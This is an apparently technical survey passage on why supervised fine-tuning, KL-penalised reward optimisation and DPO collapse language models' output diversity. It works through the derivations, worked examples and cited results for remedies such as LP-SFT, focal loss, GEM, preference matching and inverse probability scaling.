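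Many datasets have this form because of how developers build them. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026) reports that developers commonly generate several candidate replies to each prompt, but standard training uses only one. The paper's alternative keeps K replies per prompt and averages their losses, which makes standard training the case K = 1. This helps the spread of answers only if the replies differ in substance, since ten wordings of "take ibuprofen" still belong to one answer class.

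Training on one reply per prompt doesn't have to cause collapse, because models generalise between similar prompts. Suppose 100 wordings of one question each appear once, 70 with answer A and 30 with answer B. A model that treats the wordings as interchangeable minimises its loss, at 0.61, by answering A 70% of the time. A model that memorises the answer to each wording can reduce its training loss almost to zero. It has then collapsed on every prompt, even though its replies pooled over all 100 are still 70% A and 30% B.

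When the training examples all lean the same way, the collapse spreads to questions outside the training data. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, in which one option expressed, for example, an individualist view and the other a collectivist one. Every training answer came from the same side. Well before the end of the first pass through the data, the models preferred that side on nearly all test questions, including those on topics absent from training. This happened even when the base model had leaned the other way. The result is based on which option had the higher probability, so it shows how widely the preference spread but not how extreme the probabilities became on each question.

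### Repeated passes over the same examples

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Later epochs add no information about how often each answer should appear, but they give the model more chances to memorise individual examples.

When the loss on examples kept out of training rises, the model is moving away from the distribution that produced the examples, because this loss equals the fixed entropy of the data plus the divergence from the data to the model. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested models on four datasets from business customers and found that this loss began to rise after about two epochs, with no improvement in the judged quality of the replies. Adding fresh examples lowered the loss, but training beyond about two epochs was still not worthwhile. A rising loss does not by itself prove that the answers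 became less varied, since a model can also drift from the data in other ways.

More direct evidence comes from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) trained the base version of Llama 3 8B to answer mathematics problems without showing any working. Between the first epoch and the fourth, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 4.4% to 7.4%, but pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%, and the success rate with about 4,000 attempts fell from 82.5% to 63.0%.

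On any one problem, a higher chance of success per attempt means a higher chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts, so the opposite trends must come from differences between problems. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two problems. A model that always solves the first and never solves the second scores 50%, however many attempts it gets. A model with a 10% chance of solving each scores 10% with one attempt and 81% with sixteen.

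The fine-tuned model moved towards the first pattern. It became steadily more confident in its top answer, but only a small portion of its most confident answers were correct. Each problem has one right answer, so this is overconfidence rather than collapse among equivalent answers.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing equivalent answers, because they also compared how the model reached its answers. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on school mathematics problems for up to ten epochs and sampled 100 solutions to each test problem. With longer training, the shares of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic steps both fell, until most of the probability was on a single line of reasoning.

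Dang and colleagues explain this by analogy with a linear classifier. If a straight boundary separates the classifier's training examples perfectly, further training keeps enlarging the weights, which pushes the predicted probabilities toward 0 or 1. Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear models in 2018, and Dang and colleagues think something similar is likely in language models.

### Narrow data and data from one model

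Dang and colleagues saw a milder effect with broader data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for five epochs on 114,000 questions in mathematics, science and coding, and tested it on competition problems. Its success rate over 16 or 32 attempts did not fall, but its improvement soon slowed. The model was also larger and had already been instruction-tuned, so the broader data may not be the only reason for the milder effect.

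When another model (the teacher) writes the training replies, cross-entropy training fits the student to the teacher's distribution, including any collapse. If the teacher splits its answers 94/4/1/1, the student's best fit is also 94/4/1/1, with the same collapse index of 0.80 against equal shares. The teacher's sampling settings also affect what the student learns. The temperature and top-p settings that turned 40/30/20/10 into 52/32/16/0 would remove the fourth drug from the student's training data.

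Training on several teachers can offset their individual habits. If one teacher always recommends ibuprofen and another always recommends acetaminophen, a student trained equally on both should learn to split its answers evenly, even though both teachers had collapsed. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compared Llama models fine-tuned on text from one model with others fine-tuned on text from several. The single-source models had higher perplexity on human-written text, meaning they predicted it less well. The smaller Llama model, when fine-tuned on several sources, predicted human-written text better than it had before fine-tuning. These results support mixing sources, but perplexity over whole texts doesn't measure whether a model gives equivalent answers in the right proportions.

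### Rare patterns and forgotten knowledge

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the loss of variety to two causes. First, a model learns the dominant patterns in a small fine-tuning dataset and neglects the rare ones. Second, it forgets alternatives that it learned in pretraining but that the dataset does not contain. If a dataset mentions aspirin twice in a hundred headache replies and never mentions naproxen, the model would stop suggesting aspirin for the first reason and naproxen for the second.

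Fine-tuning six general-purpose models on Alpaca, a set of instructions with example replies, generally made different replies to the same prompt overlap more in words and phrases. On a scale from 0 to 100, Mistral-12B's overlap rose from 11.4 to 22.5 on short stories and from 12.7 to 44.5 on short writing tasks. The quality score for its stories also rose, from 3.9 to 4.8 out of 5, so some of the lost variety was probably bad writing. The other models followed the same pattern, except that overlap between Qwen-3-8B's stories fell slightly. That model had already been through post-training and kept trying to reason step by step.

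Klypa and Cherednichenko tested the two causes by comparing ordinary cross-entropy with two other loss functions. Focal loss multiplies the loss on each token by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so rare tokens count for more than tokens the model already predicts well.

GEM, the entropy-preserving method that Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, addresses forgetting. When it raises the target token's probability, it takes most of that probability from the likeliest competing tokens and leaves the less likely ones largely unchanged. In Li and colleagues' own tests on Llama 3.1 8B, output entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy.

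Focal loss and GEM both produced more varied text than cross-entropy. On short writing tasks with Mistral-12B, overlap was 29.3 with focal loss and 27.7 with GEM. Combining the two, a method Klypa and Cherednichenko call TOFU, reduced overlap to 21.2. Its quality score was 4.0, compared with 4.2 for cross-entropy.

These results fit the proposed causes but do not establish them. Focal loss also weakens the push towards probability one on every token the model already predicts well, so it could increase variety even in a dataset with no rare patterns.

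Neither focal loss nor GEM is designed to match the data's shares. On the 70/30 data, the optimum is about 58/42 for focal loss with γ = 2 and about 64/36 for GEM at its usual setting. Both are flatter than the data, which is useful for variety but an error when the frequencies need to be reproduced.

### How LP-SFT keeps alternatives available

LP-SFT, which Wang and colleagues developed, adds a second term to cross-entropy to protect the tokens that the base model considered plausible. It works as follows:

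1. Before training, run the base model once over the training data and store its ten most likely next tokens at every position.
2. Remove the token that actually comes next in the example.
3. Rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to 1, both for the base model and for the model in training.
4. Add the divergence between these two rescaled distributions to the ordinary loss.

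If q̂ is the base model's rescaled distribution and p̂ is the current model's, the loss at each position is

−log p(target) + μ Σ q̂ log(q̂/p̂),

where μ sets the strength of the protection and is normally 1.

Suppose each headache drug is a single token, the base model gives ibuprofen 40%, acetaminophen 30%, aspirin 20% and naproxen 10%, and the training example's answer is aspirin. Without aspirin, the base model's rescaled shares are 50% ibuprofen, 37.5% acetaminophen and 12.5% naproxen. If training raises aspirin to 92% and leaves ibuprofen at 4%, acetaminophen at 3% and naproxen at 1%, the proportions among those three are unchanged and the extra term is zero. If it instead leaves ibuprofen at 7.9% and acetaminophen and naproxen at 0.05% each, the extra term is about 1.57, and training will push acetaminophen and naproxen back up relative to ibuprofen.

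Steps 2 and 3 keep the extra term from working against the training example. Wang and colleagues calculate the target's optimal probability at a position where the base model assigned equal probability to three tokens. It would be 0.67 instead of 1 if the target stayed in the protected set, and 0.60 if the method removed the target but skipped the rescaling.

LP-SFT had a much lower collapse rate than cross-entropy. The collapse rate is the share of the base model's plausible alternatives that fine-tuning nearly eliminates. After training on UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, the rate was between 3.7% and 13.3% for cross-entropy, depending on the base model, and between 0.8% and 1.8% for LP-SFT. The table shows how accuracy on 500 mathematics problems also changed, with one attempt and with sixteen.

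| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | LP-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.6% / 80.8% | 38.7% / 79.2% | 50.2% / 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 69.5% / 89.4% | 45.2% / 81.0% | 54.7% / 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% / 44.2% | 10.8% / 45.8% | 9.4% / 42.0% |

For the two Qwen models, LP-SFT beat cross-entropy on both measures, by more on a single attempt than on sixteen. This suggests that much of the benefit came from retaining mathematical skill rather than from variety. Fine-tuning the 14B model on general instructions made it worse at mathematics under both methods, but less so under LP-SFT. On Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy did better, and it still did when Wang and colleagues trained the model on mathematics instead (70.0% against 66.2% over sixteen attempts).

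LP-SFT preserves the proportions among the alternatives but not their total probability. Its optimum still gives the target token probability one, so it does not make a model match probabilities. The model that answers aspirin 92% of the time incurs no penalty and has a collapse rate of zero, but its collapse index against equal shares is 0.74. The method does improve the chance that the other drugs will appear over many samples.

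### When the common summary holds

Supervised fine-tuning should teach a model to match a target distribution when three conditions hold. The training examples must contain the valid answers in the target proportions, either under the same prompt or under prompts that the model treats as alike. There must be enough examples for the rarer answers to appear reliably. Training must also stop before the model memorises which answer belongs to which prompt. Random-number tasks meet these conditions easily because a program can generate as many new examples as training requires. Training for several epochs on an ordinary instruction dataset, with one polished reply per prompt, may meet none of them.

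The summary is also wrong to treat the method as the deciding factor. When Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a disagreement, the default answers collapsed under supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO alike. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, the largest loss of semantic diversity came at the supervised stage. The loss was 62% with replies from two teacher models and 38% with replies from a wider range of sources. The 38% figure doesn't isolate the effect of the data, though, because that model started from the one already trained on the two teachers' replies, whose answers had already narrowed.

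## Why reward optimisation favours one answer

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and the model can learn a distribution from how often each answer appears. Reward optimisation instead scores the model's own replies. An answer's score does not depend on how often the model gives it, so the scores alone do not determine each answer's share of the replies. Those shares depend on the reference model and on small differences in reward, and training can further concentrate the replies on fewer answers.

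### Comparisons, rewards and the penalty

As Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) set out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, the reward model in RLHF usually rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two rewards into a probability of preference:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

Only the gap between the rewards matters, since adding the same number to both leaves the predicted preference unchanged. If 60% of raters prefer A, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If 99% prefer A, the gap is about 4.6. With enough comparisons and raters who behave as the formula assumes, the fitted reward model recovers these gaps exactly.

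Maximising the reward alone would put all the probability on the highest-scoring reply, even if only 51% of raters preferred it. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. If π(y) is the model's probability for reply y and π_ref(y) is the reference model's, training maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

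The second sum is the KL divergence from the model to the reference model, and β is its weight. The best possible distribution is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π\* into the objective, which then becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence from π to π\*. The first term is fixed and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

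The same formula applies when a program checks each reply and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The formula depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. If two studies scale their rewards differently, the effective difference between a β of 0.001 in one and 0.1 in the other may be smaller or larger than a factor of 100.

### Equal rewards and small gaps

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes Z:

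π\*(A)/π\*(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp[(r_A − r_B)/β].

If A and B earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their ratio stays the same as in the reference model for any β. Suppose the reference model answers the headache prompt with ibuprofen 20% of the time, acetaminophen 15%, aspirin 10% and naproxen 5%, and gives an invalid reply the other 50%. With a reward of 1 for any valid drug and a small β, the optimum removes the invalid replies and doubles each drug's share, to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Naproxen remains a quarter as common as ibuprofen, and weakening the penalty further would not change that.

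When the rewards differ, the formula raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. Raters who prefer A by 60:40 have odds of 1.5. At a β of 1, a reference model split 50:50 moves to 60:40, matching the raters. At a β of 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which is a split of about 98:2. Relative to the raters' 60:40 split, the collapse index is 0.87 and the total variation distance is 0.38. The table also shows the result for a reference model that initially strongly favours B.

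| β | Optimum from a 50:50 reference (A:B) | Optimum from a 10:90 reference (A:B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60:40 | 14:86 |
| 0.5 | 69:31 | 20:80 |
| 0.1 | 98:2 | 86:14 |
| 0.05 | 99.97:0.03 | 99.7:0.3 |

With the 10:90 reference, no row is close to 60:40. A large β preserves the reference model's preference for B, and a small β exaggerates the raters' preference for A.

Each reward applies to a whole reply rather than an answer class, so the wording of an answer can affect its share. At the optimum, a class's share is proportional to its reference share times the average of exp(r/β) over its wordings. Suppose the reference model gives ibuprofen and aspirin equal probability, with two equally likely wordings of each. Both ibuprofen replies score 1.0, while the aspirin replies score 0.8 and 1.2. Although the average rewards are equal, at a β of 0.1 aspirin gets 79% of the probability, nearly all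 of it on the wording that scores 1.2. A reward model that scores some phrasings higher can therefore shift probability between drugs that raters like equally.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum. This rules out only a probability of exactly zero, which is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the penalty prevents mode collapse. At a β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-reward answer by exp(100), which is more than 10⁴³, so in practice the model will never produce the other answer.

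### The direction of the penalty

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) made that last calculation in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that, at commonly used settings, the model that best meets the objective has lost variety, so better optimisation, more data or more computing power would not prevent the loss.

Either direction of the KL divergence can lead a language model to a target with two peaks, because the model can represent both. Many researchers had blamed collapse on the direction of the usual penalty, the reverse KL divergence, which averages log(π/π_ref) over the model's own replies. The forward version averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's replies. Textbooks call the reverse version "mode-seeking" and the forward version "mass-covering", and usually illustrate the difference by fitting one bell curve to data with two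 peaks. Minimising the reverse divergence puts the curve over one peak, and minimising the forward divergence stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast depends on the curve being too simple to fit the data.

They then derive the optimum under a forward penalty:

π\*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here too, answers with equal rewards keep their reference ratio. Changing the direction of the penalty therefore does nothing for a rare answer that is as good as a common one.

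With unequal rewards, the direction of the penalty matters more than their summary suggests. In the 60:40 example with an even reference, their formula for the forward penalty gives about 89:11 at a β of 0.1, compared with 98:2 under the usual penalty. At a β of 0.01, B's share is 1.2% under the forward penalty and less than one part in 10¹⁷ under the usual one. Both penalties concentrate the answers as β shrinks, but under the forward penalty B's share falls roughly in proportion to β instead of exponentially.

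Other researchers give the choice of divergence a larger role. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that work on verifiable rewards has concentrated on the reverse divergence and overlooked other divergences as a way to stop success over many attempts from falling. *Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces DMPO, which approximates forward-KL minimisation, and reports that it scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality for hard combinatorial problems, compared with 40.1% for a standard method. DMPO also changes the target, making each sampled reply's share proportional to its reward, so the gain cannot be credited to the direction of the divergence alone. The result is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues, who show that adding a forward-divergence penalty to a reward differs from fitting a model to a target by minimising forward divergence.

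The phrase "designed to mode collapse" covers two results. With unequal rewards and a small β, the optimum concentrates on the best-scoring answers. If the rewards are equal, the optimum leaves a skewed reference model as uneven as it was. The collapse index is then zero when measured against the reference model's own shares of valid answers.

The formula also implies that two good answers become equally common when the rarer one has a reward advantage of β times the logarithm of the reference ratio. If naproxen and ibuprofen start at 10:40 and β is 0.1, naproxen needs an advantage of 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to raters preferring it by only 53:47. GX-Chen and colleagues add the required advantage to the reward of every answer above a quality threshold.

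### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao and colleagues instead want the model's replies to match the raters' preferences when a question has no single correct answer. If raters split 60:40 between two answers, the model's replies should too. For more than two answers, the target share of each is exp(r), where r is the answer's reward, divided by the sum of exp(r) over all answers.

The standard objective reaches this target when β is 1 and the reference model gives every answer the same probability, but real reference models favour some answers over others. At a β of 1, the optimum multiplies the raters' odds by the reference odds, which is how a 60:40 preference became 14:86 in the table. As the reference model's share for an answer approaches zero, so does the optimum's share, however many raters like it. Xiao and colleagues call this preference collapse. It would happen even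 with a perfect reward model. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence, the family it belongs to, would not remove the problem, because those penalties also pull the model towards the reference.

They tested for the problem in practice by sampling two replies to each prompt and comparing their probabilities. With Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model very often assigned one reply nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect this is partly because the replies differ in length. If each token has a probability of about 0.5, a reply that is ten tokens longer is about a thousand times less likely.

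Large differences in probability between individual replies are weak evidence that models ignore minority opinions. Two long replies can differ a thousandfold in probability even if they recommend the same drug, so a model with a wide range of opinions would show such differences too. A test of preference collapse would first have to add up the probabilities of all replies that give the same answer.

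The proposed remedy replaces the penalty with a function R of the reply's own probability. Xiao and colleagues derive R by working backwards from the result they want:

1. For one prompt with answers 1 to k, training maximises Σ πᵢ[rᵢ + R(πᵢ)], with the probabilities adding up to 1.
2. At the maximum, rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) has the same value for every answer.
3. Matching requires πᵢ to be proportional to exp(rᵢ), so rᵢ must equal log πᵢ plus a constant.
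4. Combining the two conditions gives R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant.
5. The left side is the derivative of πR(π), and integrating gives R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The two constants add the same amount to the total for every distribution, so they do not affect which distribution is best. The remaining term is −log π, and its average over the model's replies is the entropy. The matching objective is therefore the expected reward plus the entropy, with the entropy given a weight of exactly 1. In the 60:40 example, maximising it gives 60:40 whatever probabilities the reference model assigned.

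The derivation assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Its result also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a reward model makes every gap between rewards twice as large as it should be, the same objective turns a 60:40 preference into 69:31.

The method failed when applied directly to OPT-1.3B, which produced unreadable text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues think the cause is the number of possible replies. OPT has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, which allows about 2.5 billion replies of just two tokens. Even if the reward model gives each meaningless string a low score, together these strings can take most of the probability. The reference model's penalty normally suppresses them.

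Their working version applies the entropy term only to replies whose reference probability exceeds a threshold, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest. They trained both models on a public set of comparisons about helpful and harmless replies, then measured the divergence between each model's relative probabilities for pairs of replies and the reward model's preferences, where 0 is a perfect match. At the settings they highlight, the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama at a β of 0.1, the improvement was smaller, from 1.53 to 1.33.

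These scores are still far from a match, and the method did not make the replies more varied. Llama's output entropy was lower with the new method (0.79) than with standard RLHF (1.05), which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the model concentrating on replies above the threshold. The replies also more than doubled in length. Xiao and colleagues accept that their threshold for natural text is somewhat arbitrary and that the two models are small.

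On questions of fact, matching has the same drawback as in the lights task. If 40% of raters prefer a persuasive error, a model that matches their preferences gives that error 40% of the time.

### Repeated rounds

Developers often run preference training several times and may replace the reference model with the latest version after each round. If they do, the factors in the formula multiply. At a β of 1, each round multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5, so ten rounds starting from 50:50 end at about 98:2, the same result as one round at a β of 0.1.

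Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, analyse this process for Identity Preference Optimization, a method in which a reply's reward is its chance of beating a reply drawn from a comparison pool. They assume that raters' preferences form one consistent ranking, with stronger preferences between answers that are further apart in it. They prove that if each round's model becomes the next round's reference, the probability of the top answer approaches 1. If the reference remains partly tied to a fixed early model, collapse is never complete, but it can come arbitrarily close when β is small or the reference follows the latest model closely. A more varied starting model does not prevent this, because its influence fades with each round. They find the same behaviour for direct preference optimisation.

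Chen and colleagues checked the result on 4,924 sets of four replies, using preferences derived from human ratings. Final entropy fell to nearly zero as the reference followed the current model more closely. They computed each round's shares from the formula rather than training a language model, so the simulation is better evidence for the mathematics than for how a real system would behave. When preferences were circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the shares could oscillate without settling.

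### Why training can go past the optimum

The penalised optimum does not explain all the collapse that researchers observe. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random number that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Since the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. But across several values of β and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one number, usually 1, which the base model gave more often. With their adjusted reward, the model gave the two numbers almost equally often in many runs.

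The way training moves the probabilities can account for this. Leave out the penalty and suppose a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.4, correct answer B with probability 0.2 and a wrong answer with probability 0.4. Correct answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6. The slope of the average reward with respect to an answer's logit, which is the exact policy gradient, is

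probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward).

For A, this is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16. For B, it is 0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08. For the wrong answer, it is 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24. A's logit rises twice as fast as B's, although both answers earn the same reward, because the model learns from an answer only when it gives that answer, and it gives A twice as often.

A's lead then grows faster the larger it gets, but the gradient also weakens as the model improves, because the gap between a correct answer's reward and the average reward shrinks to zero. If training follows this gradient in very small steps, A has 88% of the probability and B has 11% when accuracy reaches 99%. At 99.9% accuracy, they have 96% and 4%. The ratio of A to B grows without limit, but ever more slowly, and B's probability never reaches zero.

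Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, make this mechanism the centre of their argument. Their theorem gives the speed at which the log-ratio of two answers changes:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where a is an answer's reward minus the average reward. The setting is a single choice from a finite list, with an independent logit for each answer and exact gradients instead of samples. The theorem proves this equation and nothing more. Sinha and colleagues argue for complete collapse in separate steps: one answer is slightly ahead, gets a larger push, and so pulls further ahead until it has all the probability.

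That argument applies to fewer cases than they suggest. If every answer the model gives is correct, as with the headache prompt, every a is zero and the exact gradient changes nothing. Collapse then starts only if there is sampling noise or some difference in reward. Even when rewards differ, the early leader does not always win. Suppose the early leader, A, earns 0.9 and B earns 1. Once wrong answers have almost vanished, the average reward is above 0.9, so the gradient lowers A's probability and raises B's.

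The equation describes an objective without a KL penalty, although Sinha and colleagues say it holds with or without one. A penalty adds a term that pulls the ratio back towards the reference, but the pull is weak. If the example above has moved from its original 2:1 ratio to 90:10, a penalty with a β of 0.001 reduces the log-ratio by about 0.0003 per unit step, whereas the reward initially increased it by 0.08. Training can therefore overshoot the optimum early and end long before the penalty brings the ratio back, which would explain how the model in the 1-or-2 test lost an answer that the optimum keeps.

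### Inverse probability scaling

Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each answer's reward by the answer's current probability. This cancels the advantage of being common, and the push on answer i becomes

rᵢ − pᵢ Σ r,

with the sum taken over all the answers. In the example, the rewards add up to 2, so A's logit rises by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and B's by 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. B now catches up, and the shares settle at 50:50 with no wrong answers. Under the same idealised assumptions, and with no negative rewards, they prove that the shares always converge to the rewards' proportions.

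The result suits rewards of 1 and 0. With graded rewards, it lowers quality, since answers that earn 1, 1 and 0.5 would get probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%. It also works poorly with Bradley–Terry rewards, because only the differences between them are meaningful. Rewards of 1 and 0 represent the same preference as rewards of 2 and 1, but the method would give the less preferred answer no probability in the first case and a third in the second.

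In practice, nobody knows an answer's exact probability, so Sinha and colleagues estimate it from the share of sampled replies that give that answer. They build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several replies to a prompt and compares each reward with the group's average. If 8 of 16 replies give A, 4 give B and 4 are wrong, each A reply gets a reward of 1/0.5 = 2 and each B reply gets 1/0.25 = 4, so the total reward for each answer is 16. A lower limit on the estimated probability prevents the reward for a very rare answer from becoming enormous.

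They tested the method by training Gemma-3 4B Instruct on three kinds of puzzle for which all the valid answers are known. The recovery rate is the percentage of those answers that appear in samples from the trained model.

| Puzzle | GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect graphs that fit some observations | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
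| Logical rules that fit some data | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The size of the gain depends on the settings. For the cause-and-effect puzzles, Sinha and colleagues tried fifteen combinations of group size and lower limit, and the recovery rate ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The table shows the best of the fifteen results. Larger groups did not reliably help, even though they give better estimates of the probabilities.

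The method also needs to identify which replies give the same answer. A small grid experiment shows why. Two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early, then went almost exclusively to the one with more paths. Scaling by the frequency of the destination kept both in use, although the model still settled on a few paths to each. By analogy, a drug that a model can recommend in many phrasings could have an advantage over one with few usual phrasings, and an entropy bonus for individual tokens would not remove that advantage.

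### One format out of several

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) studied how reinforcement learning changes how often a model uses different solution formats, when the source of each format in the pretraining data is known. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematical text and up to three sets of worked solutions. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two recognisable styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer, and counted how many solutions followed each format.

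A 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format during its first pass through the problems. This was also when its accuracy rose most. Towards the end of training, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct fell slightly. Each problem has one numerical answer, and the formats are different ways of reaching it. But the reward is the same for correct solutions in any format, so the experiment is a fair test of what happens to alternatives that score equally.

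The most common format did not always win. Another small model, pretrained on the two code sets, began with 62% of its solutions in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's. The switch would be less complete at the penalised optimum. With a small β, that optimum removes wrong solutions and keeps the ratio of the correct ones, so each format's share is roughly proportional to its original share times its accuracy. Even if TinyGSM solutions had been correct three times as often, OpenMathInstruct1 would have kept about 42% of the two formats' combined total. The feedback in the policy gradient fits the result better, particularly since all the problems share one network, so a format that succeeds on one problem becomes more likely on the others.

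That feedback does not reliably predict which format wins either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate. This time, however, the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format and finished with lower accuracy. A one-billion-parameter model trained on all three datasets moved to ordinary language, although that format was the rarest at the start and TinyGSM's was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more capacity to solve problems in ordinary language. If so, how quickly a format improves during training may matter as much as its initial share and accuracy.

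A stronger penalty preserved some variety. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the small model trained on all three sets still favoured TinyGSM's format but kept some solutions in ordinary language. Its accuracy on a single attempt was about the same, and its success over 64 attempts no longer fell. Removing the penalty gave results similar to those at 0.001, which suggests the smaller penalty had very little effect.

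The results also depended on the training method. GRPO converged on one format too, though less steadily. Expert iteration, which collects the model's correct solutions and uses them for supervised fine-tuning, shifted the model only mildly towards one format and reached lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues think the shift was mild because each round of fine-tuning restarted from the original base model, so a format's early lead had less chance to build up.

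## How direct preference optimisation moves probability

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same penalised optimum as reward optimisation, but it learns from recorded comparisons instead of from scores on replies the model writes during training. A comparison of two replies contains no information about any third reply, and training can move a lot of probability to replies that don't appear in any comparison.

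### The loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take the formula for the penalised optimum and solve it for the reward:

r(y) = β log[π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. Putting the model in training, π, in place of π\* gives the loss for one comparison:

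loss = −log σ(m), where

m = β {log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]}.

Each logarithm inside the braces measures how much more likely a reply has become since training began. The margin m is the chosen reply's logarithm minus the rejected reply's, multiplied by β. The function σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)) turns the margin into a predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen reply. When training starts, the model equals the reference model, so for every pair m is 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. This includes pairs where the model already gives the chosen reply a hundred times as often as the rejected one.

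A training step pushes the log-probability of the chosen reply up and that of the rejected reply down. Both pushes are weighted by β(1 − σ(m)), which shrinks as the predicted preference σ(m) approaches 100%. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

### A margin is not a probability

Suppose the reference model gives ibuprofen and aspirin 20% each, and a rater prefers ibuprofen. One trained model gives them 40% and 4%, and another gives them 10% and 1%. Both trained models raise the odds of ibuprofen over aspirin by a factor of ten, so at a β of 0.1 both have a margin of 0.23, a predicted preference of 56% and a loss of 0.58. But the first doubles ibuprofen's probability, while the second halves it and raises the total probability of other replies from 60% to 89%.

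Comparing every possible pair of replies would remove this freedom, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. But a real dataset often has only two replies per prompt, so the margin can improve while both replies lose probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this effect likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) still describes DPO as tending to take the probability of both replies to zero.

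### When one of two equivalent answers always wins

The loss −log σ(m) falls with every increase in m, so no finite margin minimises it. Suppose ibuprofen and aspirin are equally good, but the data record ibuprofen as the winner every time. As in reward optimisation, the model's odds shift by a factor equal to the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. At a β of 0.1, a predicted preference of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) therefore requires a shift by a factor of 19¹⁰, about 6 trillion. By then the model gives aspirin almost no probability, yet training still pushes in the same direction, at a tenth of its initial strength.

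If the labels were split evenly, the average loss would be lowest at m = 0, and the model would keep the reference odds. But labels can easily be unanimous by chance. A single label always is, and three raters who choose at random all agree a quarter of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) point out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that even when the true preference is 80%, the few available labels may all agree, and the optimum then gives the losing answer zero probability for any β. They suggest that RLHF is less prone to this because its separate reward model is usually underfitted, which keeps the gaps between rewards finite.

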